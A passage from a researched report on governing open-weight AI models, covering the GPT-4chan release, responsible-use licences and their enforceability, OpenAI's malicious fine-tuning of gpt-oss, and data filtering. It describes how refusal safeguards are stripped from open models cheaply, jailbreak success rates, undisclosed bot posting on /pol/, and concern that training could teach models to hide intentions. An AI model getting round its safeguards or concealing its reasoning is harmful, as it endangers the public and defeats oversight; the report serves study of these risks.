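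Later evidence also counts against Kilcher's claim. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced the benchmark's multiple-choice version because a flaw could inflate scores. They also note that large models such as GPT-3 originally did worse because they were better at reproducing the errors in their training text, whereas the most capable models now often score highest. Yotsuba, which started from a more modern base model, scored 7.79 points lower on TruthfulQA after training on /pol/. GPT-4chan's gain and Yotsuba's loss would both make sense if the new training blurred what each model had learned before, since that would help a model that repeated misconceptions and hurt one that had learned to avoid them.

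The result is more useful as evidence against the benchmark, and Vee credits Kilcher with a legitimate contribution for that reason. Kilcher told Vice that he published the model so that others could reproduce his results. They would have needed the weights, but he could have sent those on request, as he offered to do with the bots' logs.

### Changing the release

The measures available to Kilcher and Hugging Face would have reduced different harms.

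| Measure | Deception on /pol/ | Abuse by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Label every post as a bot's | Ends it, but the hateful text still appears | No effect |
| Run no bots | Prevents it | No direct effect |
| Put a warning on the download page | No effect | Helps people who might misuse the model by mistake |
| Switch off the web demo | No effect | Stops people who cannot run the files themselves |
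| Vet people before they download | No effect | Fewer copies, each with a known recipient |
| Remove the model after release | No effect | Ends new downloads from that site |

Liang and Reich's statement was aimed at the bots, but Oakden-Rayner objected to the free download, and that objection would have applied even without the bots. In February 2025, a developer posting as v2ray similarly released two models trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer told people to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before putting it online. But *GPT4chan-24B* (2025), a page from Featherless, a company that offers the larger model as a service, lists that model under the MIT licence. The licence permits almost any use, so the research-only condition is a request.

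GPT-4chan already had a warning page, so adding one would have changed nothing. Such a warning helps people who don't know what they are downloading, such as a developer looking for a casual chatbot. When Cramer tried the demo with four harmless tweets, three of the replies were "off the rails", and one of those was only a racial slur. But the warning could also attract abusers. At least one commenter on the model's page praised the model for its ability to upset liberals.

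Yotsuba is close to the version for vetted researchers. frzr-labs approves each request individually and says it accepts only verifiably legitimate researchers, institutions and safety teams. Its licence also forbids posting the model's output in a public space, by hand or automatically, which is almost exactly what Kilcher did. These restrictions have two gaps. The model card bars people from sending the weights to anyone "without their prior consent", which appears to let an approved researcher pass the weights to any willing recipient who acknowledges the disclaimer. frzr-labs also runs a public demo, so anyone can obtain offensive text without applying, although the company can limit or close the demo.

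In 2022, Oakden-Rayner proposed vetting users, modelled on medical datasets whose users must describe their research and sign an agreement. Hugging Face objected that no gate could ensure research-only use, but those datasets don't meet that standard either. A signed agreement makes leaks less likely and leaves a record of who had access, even though it cannot stop a determined person from leaking a file.

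### What removal achieved

The gate came too late to contain the model. An Internet Archive record, *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), dates one public copy to 1:56 a.m. on June 7, apparently a few hours before Hugging Face's engineers in Paris finished the gate. People also shared the model by torrent, and someone uploaded what appears to be a copy, *gpt4chan_model_float16*, to Hugging Face itself. In response to the block, a commenter writing for a California company announced that the company would make extra backups of models that others might consider inappropriate.

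The block still made the model harder to get. Kilcher's video had 143,000 views within about ten days, and viewers who followed it to Hugging Face after the block found no file to download. Some would have looked for a torrent, but casual visitors probably gave up. Hugging Face also stopped distributing a model it considered harmful.

The block also affected researchers. Kilcher said that many had asked him for access to run evaluations, and they now had to rely on unofficial copies. On the model card, he had listed checksums, short codes that let people confirm that a downloaded file is unaltered. Hugging Face told him to remove them because they hinted at the torrents, but it let him keep a link to his project website, even if that site explained how to get the model. Once copies were circulating, gated access would have helped researchers more than a block and given abusers little that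 they couldn't find elsewhere.

Hugging Face had a better chance to act before the release. Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks earlier, when its gate was not ready, and a staff member later wrote that the company should have asked him to wait. A delay would have inconvenienced Kilcher little and might have kept the weights from spreading so widely. It would not have prevented others from building something similar, since GPT-J and the /pol/ dataset were both public.

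## BLOOM and Llama: licences that forbid harmful uses

Kilcher's bots did not breach GPT-J's licence, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict how people use a model. Two weeks before he published GPT-4chan, BigScience (2022), an international research collaboration, had issued a licence that would have forbidden the bots. Dated May 19, it was a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) written for BLOOM, the collaboration's multilingual language model. It lets anyone copy, alter and share BLOOM for free, provided they avoid a list of harmful uses and require later recipients to do the same. The list includes publishing text "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated".

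### What the BLOOM licence forbids

The list has thirteen entries. Some cover what people write with the model, including harassment, defamation, impersonation, harmful falsehoods and the exposure of personal information. Others cover decisions about people, such as discrimination, fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and predictions about who will commit fraud. The licence also forbids using the model to give medical advice, exploit minors or other vulnerable groups, or do anything illegal.

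BLOOM's list of forbidden uses has no entry for weapons or malicious code, so it covers most dangerous assistance only where the use is already illegal. A companion app like Chai might also escape the restrictions. The relevant entry forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities "in order to" distort people's behaviour harmfully, and a company whose chatbot simply goes along with a suicidal user can deny that purpose. The ban on medical advice, however, would stop a clinic from using BLOOM to explain test results. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the fullest legal analysis of such terms, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that blanket medical bans could harm society if they became widespread.

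*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compares 77 clauses from seven licences, including those of BLOOM and Llama 2, and finds that almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking. The licences differ in what else they forbid. Klyman reviewed the policies of 30 developers in 2024 for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Stability AI listed more than 45 forbidden uses, while the policy for Falcon 180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, was minimal. Only Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Character explicitly banned content about eating disorders.

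BigScience later adapted the BLOOM licence, with few changes, so that other developers could use it for their own models. Gorwa and Veale note that 0.54 percent of model repositories on Hugging Face used a licence of this family in September 2022. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that by 2025 responsible AI licences covered 12.1 percent of models, compared with 61.5 percent for ordinary open-source licences. The growth is probably real, but it is hard to measure exactly because the later figure may count a wider group of licences.

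### One clause from developer to user

Suppose a software company fine-tunes BLOOM to answer travel questions and publishes the result. Under the licence, the company must write BLOOM's restrictions, including the rule about labelling machine-written text, into its own terms as an enforceable provision. It must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of the original licence and mark the files it changed.

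A travel agency then uses the model to run a chatbot on its website. The agency doesn't share the weights, but BigScience defined distribution to include hosted services, so the agency must include the licence's restrictions in its terms of service. A customer who posts hotel reviews written by the chatbot must say that a machine wrote them.

BLOOM's licence defines derivatives just as broadly. If a competitor trains a new model on BLOOM's answers to make it perform similarly, the restrictions apply to that model too, even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights.

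Every step depends on the one before it. If the software company leaves out the restrictions, the travel agency may never learn of them, just as a developer who started from hakurei's model could miss EleutherAI's warning. Someone who copies a review from one website to another has not agreed to any restrictions.

The labelling clause also affects people who mean no harm. When yjernite invited comments on Hugging Face in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that the clause affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. A label would draw attention to text that is meant to pass unnoticed.

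### Llama, from application forms to a public licence

Meta first tried to control who received its model by offering the original Llama, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied. Early in March someone leaked the weights, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown requests under US copyright law against unofficial copies, but Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. The application process could not bind people who got a leaked copy, because they had never agreed to Meta's terms.

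Meta released Llama 2 for public download in July 2023, relying on licence terms rather than restricted access to limit harmful uses. Its community licence came with an acceptable use policy that forbids uses including violence, terrorism, harassment and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. When NTIA asked in 2024 whether open models could undermine people's rights in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited this policy.

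Meta has changed the licence several times. Llama 2's version forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. In July 2024 Meta dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Two months later, the licence for Llama 3.2 forbade removing the model's safety measures.

Özcan and colleagues mention reports of the best-known alleged breach, the use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Meta could not have stopped this alleged use by suspending an account or switching off a server. To get a court order, it would have had to identify the users, show that they were bound by its terms and find a court whose orders they would obey.

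### Terms in 2026

Chae and colleagues compared the use rules of several large developers in 2026. The developers below all forbid causing harm, breaking the law and deceiving people.

| Model family | Where the use rules are | Examples of further rules | Stated response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | In the community licence | Disclosure, third-party tools | Termination of the licence |
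| Gemma (Google) | In the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restriction of use |
| DeepSeek, under its own licence | In the licence | Military use, automated decisions | Restriction of use |
| Qwen | On a separate page, beside an Apache licence | High-risk uses, protection of minors | Warnings, removal and similar steps |

Google and DeepSeek can restrict use only on their own servers. BigScience reserved a similar right to restrict use of BLOOM "remotely or otherwise", but it would be hard to restrict a copy on an offline computer.

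Most popular models have licences that do not forbid harmful uses. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4 percent had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT.

### Copyright in weights

A copyright licence is permission to copy. Someone who copies a novel without permission infringes the author's copyright, and the author can sue even if the two have never dealt with each other. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the developer loses its main way to enforce its terms against people it has never dealt with.

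Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights probably have no copyright protection in the United States. They argue first that US law protects what a human being creates, and a developer chooses the data and the training method but not the billions of numbers that result. The US Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an image generator to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer's control over individual weights is at least as indirect. They also argue that weights are functional, because they are a procedure for turning an input into an output, and copyright does not cover procedures.

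Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which courts do protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that no person typed. They argue that a compiler translates a program that people wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This is a fair distinction, although a court might give more credit to the skill that goes into training.

A developer could also argue that its weights are a creative compilation of its training data. But most developers gather that data automatically from the internet, which involves little of the selection that a compilation needs for copyright protection. Many AI companies are also defending themselves against authors who claim that models contain copies of their books, and a company that called its own model a store of its training data would support that claim.

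Chae and colleagues agree that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright but note that there is no settled precedent. Even if a court found a copyright, the owner could not use it to enforce every licence term. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission itself, from promises, which the owner can enforce only as a contract. BigCode, a later project that builds models for writing software, made compliance with its use restrictions an explicit condition of the permission. BigScience was less clear. It granted the copyright permission "subject to" its terms but also called it irrevocable, and said that only patent rights would terminate. BigCode's wording is stronger, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that a condition must also be connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright. A ban on harassing people with a model's output may not meet that test, because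 harassment has little to do with copying the model.

### Agreement to the terms

Without a copyright, a developer needs a contract, which requires some form of agreement. Meta is in a fairly good position because people who download Llama from its official pages must click to accept the terms. US courts also tend to enforce terms that a website displays conspicuously, but they are more sceptical when a site merely links to its terms and the user had no real notice of them. Alibaba's policy for Qwen is even harder to enforce because the download page doesn't mention it.

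People also get models without agreeing to any terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that users regularly upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and that one web page let visitors run a Stable Diffusion image model without showing them any terms.

A valid contract can still fail in court, because US federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create a private substitute for copyright. Courts disagree about when a contract does this. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use that came with a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was equivalent to a copyright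 claim.

By that reasoning, courts are most likely to reject terms that forbid people to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley think bans on impersonation or malicious code are more likely to be enforced, because these bans protect privacy and public safety rather than controlling who may copy something. They also expect narrow, specific rules to be more enforceable than vague ones.

Computer-crime law offers developers little extra help. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that someone authorised to use a computer system does not commit hacking merely by breaking the rules for its use. Henderson and Lemley conclude that it would be a stretch to call it hacking when someone removes the safeguards from weights the developer has already released.

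### Who would notice a breach, and who would sue

A company that runs its own model can watch for breaches. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. It could close the account without going to court. The developer of an open-weight model usually learns of a breach only if the user publishes something or someone else reports it.

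Even then, a contract binds only the people who made it. In the travel example, BigScience might have a claim against the software company, but it would find it much harder to pursue a customer who agreed only to the agency's terms. Someone harassed with the model's output is not a party to any of these agreements and would normally have to rely on other law. It is also unclear who would pay for a lawsuit over BLOOM. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a research project with no product to protect, and Klyman observes that few people are paid to enforce responsible AI licences.

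Large companies could afford to sue, but Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had done so over a responsible use term by the end of 2024. They thought this was significant because there had been many opportunities. The licences of open image models forbid the kinds of abuse involved in making sexual images of real people without their consent, yet many people had used the models to make such images. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites offering these images in August 2024, the suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on a developer's licence.

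Part of the explanation may be that AI companies collect training data from websites whose own terms forbid it. A company that persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly would strengthen the case against itself. If it lost, the ruling could make everyone's terms harder to enforce.

### Apache and MIT licences beside a use policy

Some developers publish a model under a standard open-source licence and put their use rules in a separate document. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence undercuts the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and share the work. It sets out all the conditions for passing the work on, and none of them concerns harmful use. If Alibaba objected that a company had broken Qwen's usage policy, the company could answer that Alibaba had already given it permission. The MIT licence creates the same problem.

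Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that attaches Meta's Llama 4 policy, gives that policy priority over the general permission and lets the developer terminate the licence after a serious breach. This would remove the contradiction but not the problem of ownership. Their draft replaces "copyright" with "intellectual property or other rights", but a developer with no rights in its weights would gain nothing from the broader phrase and would still need each user's agreement.

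### How restrictions get lost

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to licence terms when programmers build models into software. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, for programs that named them. They then analysed the code and kept only programs that ran a model, rather than just mentioning it in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They compared each model's licence with the licences in the project's files.

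Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project where both licences were known, 35.5 percent had conflicting licences. In 85 percent of those conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model with a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes most use restrictions. Only 0.4 percent of links from such models led to a project with the same kind of licence. For copyleft licences, which require people to share their changes on the same terms, the figure was 25.3 percent. Programmers may be more likely to preserve copyleft because they have known it for decades.

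The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues read machine-learning licences as requiring an application to include the original terms, even if its own code is under another licence. When they applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which was not designed for such licences, the rate fell to 3.2 percent. Many of these programs also probably contain only the model's name and an instruction to download it from Hugging Face, not the model itself. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code may not be claiming that it covers the model, and anyone who runs the program still downloads the weights from a page that may display the original terms. The study therefore shows that programmers rarely repeat use restrictions in their licence files, but it does not show that a third of them have broken the law.

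Fine-tuned models are a clearer test because the modifier distributes altered weights, so the duty to pass on the terms plainly applies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces licences from parent models to derived models on Hugging Face. When the licence changes, it tends to go from a restrictive one, such as those for Llama, Gemma and the RAIL family, to a permissive one. The paper suggests that pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Some of these changes may be mistakes, but the next user still sees a permissive licence.

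Some of the loss is easy to repair. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and projects. Hosting sites could run a similar tool when someone uploads a derived model, which would help people who overlooked the terms but not those who removed them on purpose.

### Whether developers should restrict use at all

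The Open Source Initiative objects to use restrictions on principle. Its definition of open-source software bars licences from forbidding use in particular fields, however good the reasons. This rule lets a programmer combine hundreds of components without checking whether every author approves of the purpose.

Critics also ask who chooses the forbidden uses. Klyman found that DeepSeek and Baidu, two Chinese developers, banned content "subverting state power" and "damaging the honor and interests of the state". These policies had the same form as Meta's ban on harassment, and the public had no say in either case. Henderson and Lemley would therefore prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, since laws at least go through a political process. But they acknowledge that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech, so a private licence may be able to forbid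 offensive content that a law could not.

Licence restrictions can also deter safety researchers, while criminals can ignore them. A researcher who strips the safeguards from Llama 3.2 to find out what it can do might breach its licence, which had no exemption for good-faith research. Klyman mentions an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked AI companies for legal protection for such work.

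Defenders reply that terms can work without lawsuits. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it. Chae and colleagues similarly expect use policies to establish shared standards of conduct. This argument is most convincing for large firms and much less so for an anonymous harasser or a foreign army. Large firms have reputations to lose and lawyers who read licences, and they would rather avoid a long court case than test whether weights have copyright protection.

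Licence terms can also give a hosting site grounds to remove a model. When Hugging Face took down a model relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2023, its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence, according to Gorwa and Veale, who could not determine who had asked for the removal. Hugging Face did not need a court to decide whether the licence was enforceable. This makes removal quicker than a lawsuit, but it also means that nobody independent checked whether the model had broken the terms.

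## gpt-oss: testing a model with its safeguards removed

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 forbids removing the model's safeguards, but removing them takes little effort. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip the refusal training from Llama 3.3, another Meta model, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered copy answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. In tests by the newspaper and the AI safety group Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded these 13 million times, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the report.

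Refusal training is easy to undo because it teaches a model when to decline but leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Engineers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026). Some researchers have tried to train safeguards that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run that many steps.

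Deployers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets had this effect. A company that trains a model on its own customer emails could make its chatbot less cautious without noticing.

Losing the safeguards matters more when the model has dangerous skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the Z.ai model that Epoch AI had used to attack Firefox. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that once the researchers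 removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the result for the altered model fits what the Waterloo engineers found.

### Building the most harmful version

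Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. That rate is useful to people who run the model as released, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they removed the larger model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, and tested the result. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

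The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, which few real attackers could match.

OpenAI's researchers first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained a biology version to answer specialist questions, find mistakes in laboratory procedures and search the web. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the researchers did not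 train a version for this because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

### Scores and thresholds

Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the models' scores with those of human experts, mostly on harmless questions about skills an attacker would need. It did not publish a score that would count as High.

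The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test.

| Biology test | Task | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about hands-on know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers), 63% (strong expert) | Between the two |
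| ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published lab procedures | 54% (strong expert), 42% (median expert) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below |

The altered model did well on written knowledge but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed, even after training aimed at that weakness. Testing the released model can be misleading. On the long-form questions, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts.

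Removing refusals made no difference in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused those tasks. The altered version scored three percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of five simulated network break-ins unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach too early, and specialist training did little to fix them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of the software, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

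OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with models that people could already use. In biology, o3 scored higher than the altered model on all but one of the tests in the paper, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close on most tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the altered model about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

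OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. The company published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and an hour-long question session with the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones.

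Some of this advice made the test harder to pass. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, noticed that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to fix lab procedures. Weakness at this one skill might be all that kept a model below High. METR recommended more training on similar material, and OpenAI added a set of procedures with deliberate mistakes. The altered gpt-oss still scored below the experts, which is stronger evidence that it was below High than the same score without the extra training.

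The review was narrow, however. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks and be practical within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

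METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. Readers can compare gpt-oss's scores with those of experts and other models, but they can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

### From a low score to a release

The assumed budget and skill are more than most criminals would have, but a government could spend more. METR also identified a route that OpenAI's scenario left out. A biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then start from. The Concordia and Z.ai framework makes a related argument that a well-resourced team can strip a model's safeguards once and share the result, so that people with no special skill can download it. A threshold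 based on help to novices therefore has to account for the most capable person who might publish an altered model.

The tools around a model can also improve after its release. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss little more than a web browser and a command line. They acknowledged that it might do better if several copies shared the work, or if it were retrained on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI could rerun its tests whenever a new technique appeared, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss if the results were more worrying.

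Newer models have probably made this less of a concern for gpt-oss itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Vonk. An attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss when they could download a stronger model.

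When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models, it did not apply malicious fine-tuning to the rivals, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the claim that it added little. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals in biology, to represent what people might get by tricking the public model. But the public could reach o3 only through OpenAI's services, where the company could close accounts, so a downloadable model with the same abilities would be more useful to an attacker. For this reason, the framework recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, but OpenAI used the same High threshold for both.

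The result also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the altered model. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed. Because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, Wallace and colleagues recommended also considering a model's absolute risk.

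Another gap between the threshold and the tests is that High refers to how much a model helps a novice, while OpenAI tested what the model could do by itself. Researchers can measure help more directly by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a trial of this kind from March 2026, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. That trial did not test gpt-oss, and answering questions correctly is far short of making a weapon, but a similar trial with the altered gpt-oss would have been closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes.

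The evidence suggests that in August 2025 a skilled attacker with a few million dollars probably could not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than the models already available. That was a good reason to think the release acceptable at the time, and much better evidence than a refusal rate. But because the results favoured release, they don't show what OpenAI would have done if the results had been bad.

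### Offensive content and vulnerable users

Malicious fine-tuning measured two kinds of dangerous assistance. It would reveal little about hate speech, because a model that no longer refuses will obviously write whatever abuse a user requests. For hate speech, it is more useful to study how the unaltered model behaves for the many deployers who don't want to remove its safeguards.

OpenAI tested how well the gpt-oss models refuse requests for content that its policies forbid, including hateful content and illicit advice. On its standard set, both models scored within one or two points of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Recent models do so well on this set that it barely distinguishes between them, so OpenAI also used a harder set of long conversations, closer to what people send to a real chatbot. Both models tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on the harder set, though gpt-oss-20b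 did worse on illicit and violent requests. Both were about as resistant as o4-mini to known tricks for getting around refusals.

Long conversations test a companion app like Chai better than single questions do. But the score measures only whether another model judged the reply unsafe under OpenAI's policies, so a bland answer to a suicidal user might pass even if it doesn't direct them to help.

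OpenAI found that the gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following a deployer's standing instructions, such as a ban on certain topics, when a user tried to override them. The models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI deliberately did not train them to keep this reasoning polite or safe because it was concerned that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Someone monitoring the model may learn more from uncensored reasoning, but it can contain language that a user should not see.

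Governments have focused on the same severe risks as OpenAI. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the US government's agreements to test models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack, let alone to someone in despair.

### What OpenAI gave deployers

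OpenAI told businesses that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It advised developers to filter or summarise the model's reasoning before showing it to users, and suggested that those who encountered new tricks train the model further. It also said the models were not intended to diagnose or treat disease, although gpt-oss-120b had nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations. OpenAI published a usage policy alongside the Apache licence, an arrangement with the same legal weakness as Alibaba's policy for Qwen.

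In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text instead of chatting. A deployer writes a policy in ordinary language and submits it with a message or a draft reply, and the classifier decides whether the text breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. The deployer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas most filters learn a fixed set of rules from thousands of labelled examples and have to be retrained when the rules change.

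The operator of a companion app could write a rule about users who express a wish to die, have gpt-oss-safeguard check every message against it, and show a crisis line when it finds a match. A games forum could allow swearing but forbid racial abuse. OpenAI acknowledged that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that its reasoning takes time and computing power. A busy service might therefore use a small, fast filter for most messages and use gpt-oss-safeguard only for doubtful ones.

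These classifiers restore some of the protection that a closed model's provider gives its users, but only if the deployer chooses to install them. They would be most useful in a case like Chai's, where one company controlled the app.

### How common worst-case testing is

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example publicly. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed developers' evaluations of 37 open-weight model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It proposed four standards for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

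The 36 families were not necessarily unsafe to release. A small model far behind the leading ones hardly needs a test that costs millions of dollars. The Concordia and Z.ai framework recommends simpler evaluations for such models, but calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary for models near the frontier. Some companies may also test more than they publish. In the Financial Times report, Google said that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations", and a person close to Meta said that the company assesses its models' capabilities before releasing them. Neither statement, as published in The Irish Times, specifies whether the companies test versions of their models without refusals.

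Developers also differ in how clearly they describe the attacker they have in mind. The threat actor taxonomy compares the safety policies of twelve companies and finds descriptions ranging from "low-skilled" to a computer science student with three months and $1 million. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published one. Without a description of the attacker, a reassuring score is hard to interpret, because a model that is safe in a teenager's hands might still be dangerous if a professional team used it.

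A developer can do a simpler version of OpenAI's test at much lower cost. Apertus is a family of fully open models from Swiss public institutions. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers removed the refusals from a copy of each release candidate, tested the copy and gave outside evaluators access to it. They also required a manual evaluation before releasing any candidate. This approach would have caught the hidden ability that gpt-oss showed on the long-form biology questions, because removing refusals reveals what a model can already do. It would not show what an attacker could teach the model through months of specialist training.

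## Deep Ignorance: filtering what a model learns

An attacker who strips the refusals from a model gets access to whatever it learned in training. A developer can make that access less useful by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training text, which researchers call pretraining data filtering. An attacker can still fine-tune the filtered model, but has to teach it the missing subject.

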